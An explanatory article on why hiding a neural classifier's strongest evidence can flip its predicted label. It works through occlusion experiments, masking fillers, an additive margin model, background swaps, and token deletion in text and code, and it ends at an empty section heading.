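# Why hiding a classifier's strongest evidence can flip its predicted label

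## What happens to a prediction when its strongest evidence is removed

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might assign a photograph to a breed of dog, a review to a star rating, or a piece of source code to the algorithm it implements. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples which features tend to go with each class. Researchers often probe a network by hiding part of an input and running the network again. Usually its confidence in the first answer falls somewhat, but sometimes the answer changes to another class, which is called a label flip. Researchers have offered several explanations for flips. Other evidence in the input may determine the new label, the mask itself may act as evidence (missingness bias), or training may have left the weaker features with poor weights (undertrained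 features).

### The Pomeranian and the tennis ball

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe an early case in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters, on the ImageNet 2012 collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Then they slid a grey square across a test photograph. At each position, they recorded the probability the network gave to the correct class and the label it ranked first.

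One of the photographs showed a Pomeranian with a ball. The top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. The probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" where the square hid the face but left the ball in view.

Zeiler and Fergus were studying a different question, whether the network finds the object or relies on its surroundings, and they took the drop in probability as a sign that it finds the object. They report the flip in a figure caption but don't explain it. The natural reading is that the ball was already in the picture and became the top prediction once the face was covered. This fits the caption's condition that the ball stay visible. But the grey square also adds something new to the picture, and one photograph isn't enough to show how much that contributed to the flip.

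Two further photographs in the same figure show that strong activity inside a network does not reliably identify the evidence a prediction depends on most. In a picture of a car, the most active high-level filter responded to text on the bodywork, but hiding a wheel reduced the classifier's confidence in the correct class more than hiding the text did. In a picture with several objects, the most active filter responded to faces, but the classification depended on the dog.

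### Logits, probabilities and saliency

The last layer of a neural classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Here S_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted label flips exactly when another class's logit exceeds that of the originally predicted class. The margin is the difference between the predicted class's logit and the highest logit among the other classes.

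Probabilities alone do not show which logit changed. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, note that a class can lose probability because there is less evidence for it or a different class has become more likely. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, faced the same ambiguity when generating images that a network would score highly for a chosen class. They maximised the class's logit rather than its probability, since the probability can rise just because the other classes' scores fall.

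The same paper by Simonyan and colleagues treats a pixel's saliency as its influence on the class score. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and each pixel's weight in that function is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The pixels with the largest derivatives need to change least to move the score most. Because these derivatives measure the effect of small changes, the saliency map can mislead about the effect of removing something large, such as a whole face.

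Here, a "salient feature" is any part or property of an input that strongly affects the classifier's score for the class it predicts, however one measures the effect. The feature need not belong to the object being classified. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) found that their networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for photographs.

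Parts of an image can also count against a class, and the method of Zintgraf and colleagues marks these as well as the parts that count for it. When the network GoogLeNet classified a picture of a tabby cat, the ear counted strongly for "tabby cat" and large parts of the face counted against it, perhaps because the face looked more like another kind of cat. Hiding those parts of the face would raise the probability the network assigns to "tabby cat".

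### Ways of suppressing a feature

Suppressing a feature means removing, covering, blurring, replacing or otherwise disrupting it so that the classifier can no longer use it as before. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that explain a model by taking features away. These methods share a difficulty, which is that most models need a value for every input. An image network, for example, can't accept a picture with missing pixels, so other values have to replace the ones removed.

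The simplest filler for the removed region is a constant, such as zero or mid-grey. Other methods extend the neighbouring pixels across the region, blur it, or use a generative model to fill it with something plausible (inpainting). Another option is to average the network's output over many different fillings, which statisticians call marginalising.

All of these have side effects. Blurring leaves large, smooth objects such as mountains recognisable, and Covert and colleagues argue that it does not fully remove a feature, because the output still depends on what was there. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) note in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a patch of a single colour may itself contribute to the output in unpredictable ways. In their experiments, the colour of the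 patch changed how important the covered features appeared. Random pixel values, which their software offers as an alternative, lower the risk of introducing a new feature.

Some methods change the training instead. They either train a network on inputs with gaps, so that it learns to treat zeros as missing values, or train a separate model for every subset of features. Separate models need no filler. But because they differ from the original network, they can show which label the remaining evidence supports without explaining why the original network's prediction flipped.

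Removing evidence is easier in text than in images. A text classifier processes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and deleting a token simply makes the sequence shorter. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports how often deleting the most important token changes the prediction, and what fraction of the tokens must be deleted before it changes. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process each patch as a token, so an experimenter can delete a patch instead of covering it with a grey square.

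A variable in source code must have a name, so an experimenter can't delete the name but can change it without changing what the program does. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) describes a test that replaces the original names with random ones. According to *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026), a language model's output can change when the original names are removed or when names contradict the code, even though the program still does the same thing. A contradictory name removes a clue and adds a false one, so a flip that follows it is weaker evidence about what the rest of the program supported than a flip that follows a random name.

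### When the label flips

Suppose that each feature adds a fixed amount to each class's logit, whatever else is in the input. Such a classifier is additive. Let A be the predicted class and B a rival. Write dᵢ for the amount that feature i adds to A's logit minus the amount it adds to B's, and b for the difference between the two logits when no feature is present. The margin is then

m = b + Σ dᵢ, summed over all features.

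Now suppress a set S of features. Their terms drop out, and the filler in their place adds a term of its own, r:

m′ = b + Σ dᵢ + r, summed over the features outside S.

The label flips to B when m′ is below zero, which happens when the suppressed features together contributed more than m + r. With a neutral filler (r = 0), the label flips only if the default and the remaining features together favoured B before any features were hidden.

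Because dᵢ is a difference between two classes, a feature can strongly favor the predicted class over one rival but not over another. Zintgraf and colleagues examined a photograph of an elephant for which the top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The evidence for each raw score looked much the same, and the ears stood out as the deciding feature only after softmax, which makes each class's probability depend on the other classes' scores. Hiding the trunk might lower all three scores about equally and leave their order unchanged. With many classes, the flip condition applies to each rival separately, so the top class after suppression need not be the original runner-up.

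In an invented example, the Pomeranian's face adds 5 to the logit for "dog" and its fur adds 1, while the ball adds 3 to the logit for "ball". The default and the filler add nothing. With logits of 6 and 3, softmax gives "dog" a probability of 95%. Hiding the face lowers the "dog" logit to 1, which raises the probability of "ball" from 5% to 88% even though its logit stays at 3. If the logit for "ball" had been only 0.5, "dog" would still have been the predicted label after the face was hidden, with a probability of 62%.

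The table extends the invented example. The columns for face, fur and ball give each feature's dᵢ, so evidence for "ball" is negative.

| Version | b | Face | Fur | Ball | r | m | m′ | Label with the face hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ball | 0 | +5 | +1 | −3 | 0 | 3 | −2 | ball, 88% |
| Weak ball | 0 | +5 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.5 | dog, 62% |
| Weak ball, filler resembling a ball | 0 | +5 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 | 5.5 | −0.5 | ball, 62% |
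| No ball, default towards "ball" | −1.5 | +5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | −0.5 | ball, 62% |
| No ball, same default, fur better learned | −1.5 | +5 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 1.5 | dog, 82% |

If other evidence flips the label, the responsible term is the sum over the remaining features, as with the strong ball. If the mask flips it, the responsible term is r, as with the weak ball, which changes the label only when the filler adds to the evidence for "ball". If the weaker features were badly learned, the remaining dᵢ are too small to outweigh b, and a picture with no ball in it can still be labeled "ball". In that case, better weights on the fur would have kept the original label. The third and fourth versions produce the same label at the same confidence after suppression, so the output on the masked picture cannot by itself identify the cause. The causes can also combine, since m′ is a sum and several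 terms may each lower it.

Brendel and Bethge built a family of additive image classifiers called BagNets. A BagNet computes logits for each small patch of an image separately, averages them over the whole image and passes the averages through softmax. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet test images. An additive rule can therefore perform well on a hard task, and a map can show how much each patch contributes to a BagNet's output.

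### How often the label holds

Removing a single feature usually does not change the predicted label. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested text classifiers that sort questions by topic and reviews by rating. These models use attention, which gives each word or sentence a weight and then takes a weighted average. The weights add up to one. Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one again, and checked whether the top class changed. In the vast majority of cases it did not. This surprised them because their main models typically spread attention over ten or fewer sentences.

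Part of their explanation is that the relevant signal is spread across a document. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which would be enough. Because of this redundancy, several dᵢ are positive and the sum stays above zero without the largest. Another part may be that the sentence with the most attention was not always the most salient, so a low flip rate can mean that the experimenter removed the wrong sentence. When Serrano and Smith removed items one after another until the decision flipped, attention was often an inefficient guide. For ten of their 16 models with an encoder (a component that lets neighbouring words influence each other's representation), ordering items by gradients instead of attention flipped the decision with fewer removals on more than half of the test inputs.

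An image experiment points the same way. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a classifier's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Suppressing any one of eight selected features lowered the evidence for the correct aircraft class only slightly, if at all, and never flipped the predicted label. The experiment sensibly separated the effect of suppression from the distortion that the autoencoder introduces on its own, which is in effect an attempt to keep r out of the result. But one such feature is much smaller than a dog's face, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of removing a large group of features together.

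Hiding the names in source code can even improve a model's answers. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* tested how well language models recognise algorithms in programs. When names were replaced with random ones, recall (the share of real instances that a model finds) fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. Precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) rose by 5 points for GPT, 12 for Llama and 17 for Mixtral. The paper suggests this may be because some of the original names were misleading, since a method named "sort" need not implement the sorting algorithm in question. These figures are totals over a dataset and don't track individual flips, but they are consistent with the names having been a salient feature for wrong answers as well as right ones.

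### What the additive picture leaves out

In most networks, a feature's contribution depends on which other features are present. To measure this dependence, Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid and replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, first one patch at a time and then all of them together. In an additive classifier, the joint loss of evidence equals the sum of the single losses. VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, came close to this for parts more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between parts. Brendel and Bethge compared the joint loss with the sum using correlation, which would be perfect even if the joint loss were always exactly twice the sum.

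*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that transformers, the networks behind most current language models, cannot because of their structure represent an additive model, which scores a text by summing a weight for each token, except in trivial cases. Suppose a text consists of the word "perfect" repeated several times. An additive model adds the word's weight at each repetition, so the score keeps climbing. In a transformer, the attention weights sum to one, so the attention layer averages identical vectors and returns the same vector at any length. The proof ignores information about word order, which real transformers do have. Leemann and colleagues therefore also trained standard transformers on artificial data that followed an additive rule, and the outputs for repeated words stayed almost constant.

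Attention weights are computed from scores with a softmax, so they sum to 1, and removing a token raises the weights of those that remain. For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first receives a weight of about 0.79 and the others about 0.11 each. Removing the first token raises the other two weights to 0.50 each, more than four times their previous values, even though their scores haven't changed.

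Whether this rescaling changes the label depends on what else enters the score. If the attention average were the whole score, rescaling would multiply all the remaining contributions by the same factor, so a positive sum would stay positive. But transformers also carry information around the attention step through skip connections. In an invented example, the skip connections add a fixed 0.2 in favour of class A, the strong token has a value of +2 for A, and the weak tokens have values of −1 and 0. The margin starts at about 1.67. If the strong token is removed and the other weights stay the same, the margin falls to about +0.09 and the label is still A. If the weights readjust, the margin becomes 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 and the label flips to B.

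Experimenters who work directly on attention weights must choose between these two calculations. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights because, they argued, the document's representation would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. Their choice is reasonable, but it gave the remaining sentences more weight than they had in the original decision. Experimenters who delete a token from the input don't face this choice, because the network recomputes all its attention weights.

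Leemann and colleagues propose describing each token by two numbers instead of one. A token's value is its effect when it stands alone, and its importance is its weight against the other tokens. When they removed up to ten random tokens from a sentence, this description predicted the model's new output with up to 70% less error than the best competing method. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. Removing enough of those other words gives a word like "the" a larger share of the total weight, so the label after suppression can depend on tokens that barely affected the original prediction.

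## The view that other evidence in the input takes over

A photograph of a dog with a ball contains evidence for two labels, but a classifier outputs only the class with the higher score. On the view that other evidence takes over, the evidence for the second label was in the input from the start, but the salient feature outweighed it. Once an experimenter suppresses that feature, the remaining evidence determines the label, as the tennis ball apparently did in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph.

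This view doesn't require the mask to have any effect of its own, or training to have gone wrong. If it is correct, evidence for the rival class should be detectable in the untouched input. Hiding that evidence should make the classifier more confident in its original label, and moving it into another input should shift the classifier's prediction for that input towards the rival class.

### A cat and a dog in one picture

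*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) examines a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The network VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 and "tiger cat" 0.1. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so "boxer" led by ln(0.40/0.1), or about 1.4. Suppressing evidence in the image would put "tiger cat" ahead of "boxer" if it lowered the "boxer" logit by 1.4 more than the "tiger cat" logit.

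Selvaraju and colleagues covered one square of the picture at a time, using squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide, and mapped how the score for "tiger cat" changed. Covering some regions lowered the score, so those regions are evidence for the cat. Covering other regions raised the score, and they suggest this may be because those regions contain other classes that the network confuses with the cat.

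Elsewhere in the paper, "score" means the logit. If it does here too, the map shows that the covered part of the picture had been lowering the cat's logit, since the logit rose when that part was covered. The view requires only that the rest of the picture outweigh the cat, which could happen without changing the cat's logit. If the score was a probability, it could have risen simply because the logit for "boxer" fell. In both cases, covering that part shifts the balance towards the cat.

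Grad-CAM is a method for finding such regions without covering any of the input. It uses the last convolutional layer of a network, where each learned filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. The method weights each map by the average derivative of a chosen class's logit with respect to the points in that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which leaves a coarse heat map of the evidence for the class.

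The discarded negative values matter for this view because Selvaraju and colleagues expect them to fall on objects of other classes. When they kept the negative values, the error in locating the labelled object rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. They also reversed the sign of the derivatives to map the regions whose removal should make the network more confident of a chosen class. Even after an adversarial attack made VGG-16 label the photograph "airliner" with probability above 0.9999, the heat maps for the cat and the dog still highlighted the right animals. Evidence for a class can therefore remain inside a network that gives that class a probability of almost zero. The cat and dog maps are single illustrations, though, and the paper does not report how often covering a region flips a label.

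### Showing the classifier one object at a time

A more systematic experiment hides everything except one object. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the Explainer, to draw one mask per class around the parts of a picture that a fixed classifier uses for that class. The classifier was VGG-16, adapted to VOC-2007, a collection of photographs with 20 classes, several of which often appear in one picture.

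They took the test pictures that contained a bottle, car, cat, dog or person. For each picture, they kept only the region inside one class's mask and recorded the probability of the class they knew to be present. The table gives the average probabilities in per cent.

| Class in the picture | Whole picture | Bottle region only | Car region only | Cat region only | Dog region only | Person region only |
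|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 20.6 | 15.3 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Car | 70.5 | 6.7 | 62.9 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| Cat | 72.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 60.6 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Dog | 58.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 57.6 | 4.6 |
| Person | 69.4 | 8.9 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 71.0 |

The classifier's evidence for each class is largely in that class's own region. A dog scores 57.6% without its surroundings, almost the same as in the whole picture. The probability of "person" even rises slightly when everything else is removed. Other objects may have lowered it in the whole picture, because several classes can share the probability there, as Stalder and colleagues warn.

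With 20 classes, a classifier with no preference would give each class 5%, and most of the wrong-region figures are close to that. These figures do not establish that labels flipped. When only the car region of a picture with a person remains, "person" falls from 69.4% to 6.2%, but the table does not show whether the other 63 points went to "car" or spread over all the remaining classes. Many pictures of people presumably contain no car, in which case the car mask leaves little more than a black rectangle. The average mixes those pictures with the relevant ones, which contain both a person and a car.

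Masks from other methods isolated the objects less well. Stalder and colleagues adapted RTIS, an earlier mask-drawing network, to the same data. When only the supposed dog region remained visible, the classifier gave pictures of cats a 59.2% probability of "cat" with RTIS masks, compared with 6.3% with the Explainer's masks. The researchers attribute the difference to RTIS masks being larger and less precise. An experimenter who uses a loose mask can leave much of a salient feature visible and wrongly conclude that the label survived without it.

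### Editing objects out of a scene

*Interactive Classification for Deep Learning Interpretation* (Cabrera, Hohman and colleagues, 2018) describes a browser tool in which a user paints over an object in a picture. An inpainting algorithm fills the gap based on the surrounding image, and a small image network immediately classifies the result. The network correctly labelled a photograph of cars driving past moored boats as "dock". When the user replaced the masts of a couple of the boats with sky, the label changed to "ocean liner".

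This example fits the view well. The boats remained in the picture, and a boat without a mast looks more like a liner. The masts probably counted for "dock" and against "ocean liner", so removing them would have lowered the first score and raised the second. The filler was plausible sky, which is less likely than a grey block to add evidence of its own, although it still could have.

Another of their examples is harder to explain. The label for one picture changed from "water bottle" to "concert" after a user removed a person from the picture. The user did not remove the bottle, so the person must have contributed to the first label's lead, perhaps because bottles often appear with people in training photographs. But a person seems at least as likely to be evidence for a concert. The published account does not describe what else in the picture could have supported the new label.

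In a third picture, the classifier's label for a baseball player did not change after the user replaced the ball, glove and base with brown dirt, because the remaining evidence favoured the same label. Cabrera and colleagues chose these pictures to show surprising failures and surprising resilience, and they do not report how often either occurs.

### Backgrounds as rival evidence

Experiments with backgrounds give this view its best support because they show which class the classifier shifts toward. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and separated the objects from their backgrounds. They then pasted the objects onto backgrounds from other photographs.

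For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class even though the object was still in full view. The most effective insect background made the classifier label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. So evidence for a class can change the label of another picture when it is moved there, as the view predicts. However, the 87.5% is a worst case, since it needs only one successful background per object. The experiment also strengthened the competing evidence instead of suppressing the salient feature.

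Pasting an object onto a new background leaves rough edges, which could confuse a classifier regardless of what the background shows. Xiao and colleagues controlled for this by pasting objects onto other backgrounds of the same class and onto backgrounds of random classes, so that both sets of pictures had the same kind of edges. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that they trained on the nine classes, classified 89.9% of the first set correctly and 75.6% of the second. The difference of 14.3 percentage points is due to what the backgrounds show. For a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet collection, the difference was 6.0 points, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller.

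Researchers hid the object in each picture completely by tiling a strip of the background over the rectangle around it. A ResNet-50 trained on nine classes labeled 96.3% of the original pictures correctly, but only 43.6% of the pictures without their objects. Random guessing would get 11% right. Hiding the object therefore flipped the label in at least about half of the pictures. In most of the others, the background alone was enough to keep the correct label.

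Backgrounds therefore often support the same label as the object, as when a fish appears in front of something that suggests fish, which is usual in ordinary photographs. Xiao and colleagues estimate that their standard model needed the background to classify 35% of the pictures correctly. The background misled the model on only 3%, meaning that the model got the object right on a random background but gave the original picture the same wrong label as the background alone. Rival evidence strong enough to beat a visible object is rare in natural pictures. Weaker rival evidence, which would win only after the object was hidden, could be much more common, but the 3% figure does not measure it.

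A retraining experiment shows that the background's influence depends on what the model learned in training. Xiao and colleagues trained a model on objects with random backgrounds, so that the background no longer helped to predict the label. They then tested it on objects that always had a background from one particular wrong class. Its accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 48.8% for a model trained on ordinary pictures. The retrained model had learned to give the background almost no weight, and it did barely better than guessing on pictures without the object. It was also less accurate on ordinary pictures, at 73.2% compared with 86.0% for the other model.

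### How much of the contest is a vote

More recently, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how the outcome changes as the background becomes less suited to the object. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs by inpainting and inserted objects from other classes. To define the distance between classes, they used the vector of weights from which a classifier computes each class's logit. Two classes are close when their vectors point in similar directions. They averaged the distances over ten classifiers to get one scale for all the tests.

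Across 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairs to the most distant. The margin formula can explain this. A background that suits a closely related class adds to the logits of both the object's class and its rival, so the difference between them changes little. A background that suits a distant class adds mainly to the rival's logit. For a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with human surroundings, accuracy instead rose with distance, and Bersch and colleagues do not know why.

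Six representative models also classified the backgrounds with no object at all. On average, they still named the missing object correctly for 13.3% of the backgrounds, from a list of 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong labels were among the 25 classes nearest to the missing object's class, compared with only 2.9% when labels and pictures were paired at random. Hiding an object should therefore often produce a new label that is related to the old one.

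To study how competing evidence affects the label, Bersch and colleagues used ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that collects information from all its image patches in one extra token, which determines the final label. They decoded each patch separately into a class. In some of the misclassified pictures, many patches decoded to the correct class even though the final label was wrong. The correct class was among the top five in 98.7% of these cases, with a median rank of second, so the evidence for the object was present but narrowly outweighed.

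A simple rule corrected 4,277 of these errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. It swapped the first and second classes when their logits were close, the patches supporting the second class formed a tighter cluster, and the classes were not closely related. Bersch and colleagues chose the rule's thresholds on the same images, so these figures probably overstate how well it works, although fixed thresholds also produced a net gain on four other transformers. The researchers describe the rule as a diagnostic tool and say that it does not establish the cause of the errors.

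Most of the fall in accuracy came instead from pictures in which few patches recognised the object at all, which became more common as the background became less suitable. This is a problem for an additive version of the view, in which the object would contribute the same evidence on every background. In ViT-B/16, the background appears to affect whether evidence for the object forms at all. Similarly, when an experimenter hides an object, evidence for another label that was too weak to notice in the full picture could grow because the object no longer interferes with it. Such a flip would still depend on the original input, but the rival evidence would not have been at full strength before the object was hidden.

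### The words that hold a document in its class

Text allows a cleaner test because a deleted word doesn't need to be replaced with filler. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) defines an explanation of a document's classification as a set of words whose deletion changes the predicted class, when deleting only some of those words would not.

For an additive classifier with two classes, you can find the smallest set of words whose deletion flips the label by deleting the word with the largest contribution, dᵢ, then the next largest, and so on until the margin falls below zero. Other classifiers require a search because deleting one word can change how much another contributes.

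Such an explanation identifies the evidence for the old label and, once the classifier has run on the shortened text, the new label too. It does not identify the reason the new label won. Take an invented classifier of film reviews that starts at −0.5, slightly towards "negative", before it reads any words. "Superb" adds 3 to the margin and "dull" subtracts 2. Now compare two reviews:

| Review | Margin | Margin without "superb" | New label |
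|---|---|---|---|
| "Superb acting, dull plot" | 0.5 | −2.5 | negative |
| "Superb acting" | 2.5 | −0.5 | negative |

The explanation for both reviews is the single word "superb". In the first review, deleting it leaves "dull" to determine the label, which fits the view. The second review contains no negative word, so the classifier falls back on its default when "superb" is deleted. A list of words whose deletion flips the label therefore supports the view only when the remaining words favour the new class. Deleting "dull" as well is a quick way to check this. It leaves the first review with a margin of −0.5, so most of that review's evidence for "negative" came from "dull".

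If a document repeats the same point in many sentences, many words will have to be deleted before the label changes, and little text may remain. The new label could then reflect a default or the classifier's reaction to a very short text. A flip after one or two deletions from a long document is better evidence that the input already contained strong support for the new label.

### Distractor tokens in source code

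In *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023) looked for tokens in source code that lower a model's confidence in its prediction. They call a token a distractor if removing it changes the confidence by at least 0.1 without changing the predicted label. This definition includes both increases and decreases, but the relevant tokens here are those whose removal raises confidence, because they were evidence for another answer.

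Rabin and colleagues found distractors with delta debugging, an algorithm programmers use to shrink a program that triggers a fault. The algorithm splits a program into chunks and tries deleting each one. If the model still predicts the same label, the algorithm keeps the shorter program and continues from there. Otherwise it tries smaller chunks. It stops when deleting any single remaining token would change the predicted label. They recorded the model's confidence after each successful deletion.

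Code2Seq, one of the models tested, predicts the name of a Java method from its body. For a method called "equals", deleting a variable named "otherCast" and the dot after it raised the model's confidence from 0.32 to 0.44. In another method, deleting the keywords "throw" and "new" lowered its confidence from 0.86 to 0.75, so those keywords had supported the prediction.

The table gives the share of programs, out of samples of 1,000, in which some deletion raised the model's confidence by at least 0.1.

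| Task | Model | Programs with a rise | Largest rise reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding vulnerabilities | RNN | 42.1% | 0.48 |
| Finding vulnerabilities | CNN | 32.2% | 0.49 |
| Naming methods | Code2Vec | 46.2% | 0.72 |
| Naming methods | Code2Seq | 44.9% | 0.55 |
| Finding misused variables | RNN | 85.0% | 0.45 |
| Finding misused variables | Transformer | 79.8% | 0.59 |
| Matching code to a search query | CodeBERT | 28.5% | 0.46 |

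Competing evidence is evidently common in programs. Rabin and colleagues suggest that Code2Vec may be the most susceptible to distractors, since it showed the largest changes. But how much a prediction's probability can rise depends on the task. Finding vulnerabilities and matching code to queries each have only two possible answers, so the predicted answer has a probability of at least 0.5. As long as the label stays the same, its probability cannot rise by more than 0.5, and the largest rises for those tasks come close to that limit. A method can have many possible names, so the top prediction can start at a much lower probability and rise further.

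The study cannot show a label flip, because the algorithm rejects every deletion that changes the label. In the two-answer tasks, a distractor must have supported the other answer, at least in effect. In method naming, removing a distractor could have lowered the scores of many different names, and the confidence figure does not show which ones. Rabin and colleagues also measured each change against the previous, already shortened program, so a token that acts as a distractor late in the process may have had a different effect in the complete program.

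Martens and Provost's set of words is necessary for the label, since the label changes without it, while the shortened program is sufficient, since the model gives the same label when given nothing else. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary if the rest of the program contains enough other evidence for the same label. Only the necessity test changes the label, so it is the more direct way to look for cases where other evidence takes over. It would be useful to then run the sufficiency test on the new label. If a small group of the tokens left after a flip produces the new label alone, the evidence for that label was probably in the program from the start.

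### Suppressing shape, texture or colour throughout a picture

The experiments so far suppress a region, a word or a token, but a classifier can also depend on a property of the whole input. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much accuracy remained.

Burgert and colleagues were responding to an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the surface of a chair. Convolutional networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people tended to classify them by shape. Burgert and colleagues argue that the texture covered the background as well as the object, so more of the image supported the texture's class. The texture also carried colour and fragments of shape. A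 network could therefore choose the chair in these images without depending much on texture in ordinary photographs.

Burgert and colleagues disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid breaks up the overall outline, while a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up the parts. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges, and colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. They checked the shape and texture methods on 800 ImageNet pictures by measuring how much of the edges and fine detail remained, with the original picture scored as 1. Smoothing reduced texture to 0.52 and shape to 0.80. Shuffling on the 6-by-6 grid reduced shape to 0.18 and left texture at 1.00. The shape test was therefore much more severe than the texture test, which makes the two losses harder to compare directly.

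Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted pictures into 16 categories. The figures are percentages of the accuracy each achieved on the original pictures.

| | Texture suppressed | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | – | – | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network | – | – | 65% |
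| People | – | – | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without fine texture but lost most of it without local shape. With modern training, the same kind of network kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues suggest that stronger regularisation and more varied training images encourage a network to use more kinds of feature. With that redundancy, losing one kind of feature would change the label less often.

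Networks also depend on different features for different types of picture. Burgert and colleagues repeated the tests on ordinary photographs, medical images and remote-sensing images. Models for ordinary photographs depended most on shape, models for medical images depended most on colour, and models for remote sensing relied more heavily on texture. Converting to greyscale may therefore change a medical image's label but not a photograph's.

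These results show when a network loses the correct answer, but not which answer replaces it. In the main comparison with people, a network's answer counted as correct only if its probability was above 0.5, so a network could lose accuracy while its top label stayed the same. Burgert and colleagues found nearly identical patterns when they counted the top label regardless of its probability, which suggests that many of the losses were real flips. Even then, a shuffled picture of a dog counts as the same error whether the network labels it a cat or a clock. The network might choose "cat" because of fur that was visible all along, whereas it could choose "clock" because of the edges between the shuffled pieces.

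## The view that the mask itself changes the label

Covering a dog's face with a grey square removes evidence but also adds the square to the image. This view holds that the added square causes many label flips. In the margin formula, the filler's term r pushes the margin below zero in these cases, even if the features still visible do not favour the new class.

If the mask itself changes the label, hiding unimportant parts of a picture should flip labels too. Pictures of quite different things, masked in the same way, should tend to get the same few labels, because they share the mask. Changing the filler should also change how often the label flips, even when the hidden content stays the same.

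### Why a convolutional network cannot leave a hole

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Every cell under the grid must hold a number, so the network cannot skip a region. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the resulting errors missingness bias. They point out that black, a popular filler because its pixel values are zero, is still an arbitrary choice when only part of the image is masked.

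A filter that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from its left-hand neighbour outputs 0 on a plain wall with a brightness of 5 everywhere. If a mask sets the right half of the wall to 0, the filter outputs 5 at the two pixels beside the boundary. The mask has created a sharp vertical edge that was not in the photograph, and later layers combine edges into shapes. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) set a central square to zero at every layer of ResNet-50, and a band of high activity appeared along the top edge of the square.

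A vision transformer doesn't need the filler, because its attention layers can process any number of patch tokens. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 gives 196 tokens. Jain and colleagues delete the tokens for the hidden patches before the first attention layer, and the remaining tokens keep the codes that record their positions. Deleting a token removes its whole patch, even if the hidden region covers only part of it, so this method removes slightly more than the region itself.

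Dropping tokens leaves no filler colour and no artificial edge. It isn't perfectly neutral, since the remaining tokens still gain attention weight.

### Crosswords, mazes and cartons

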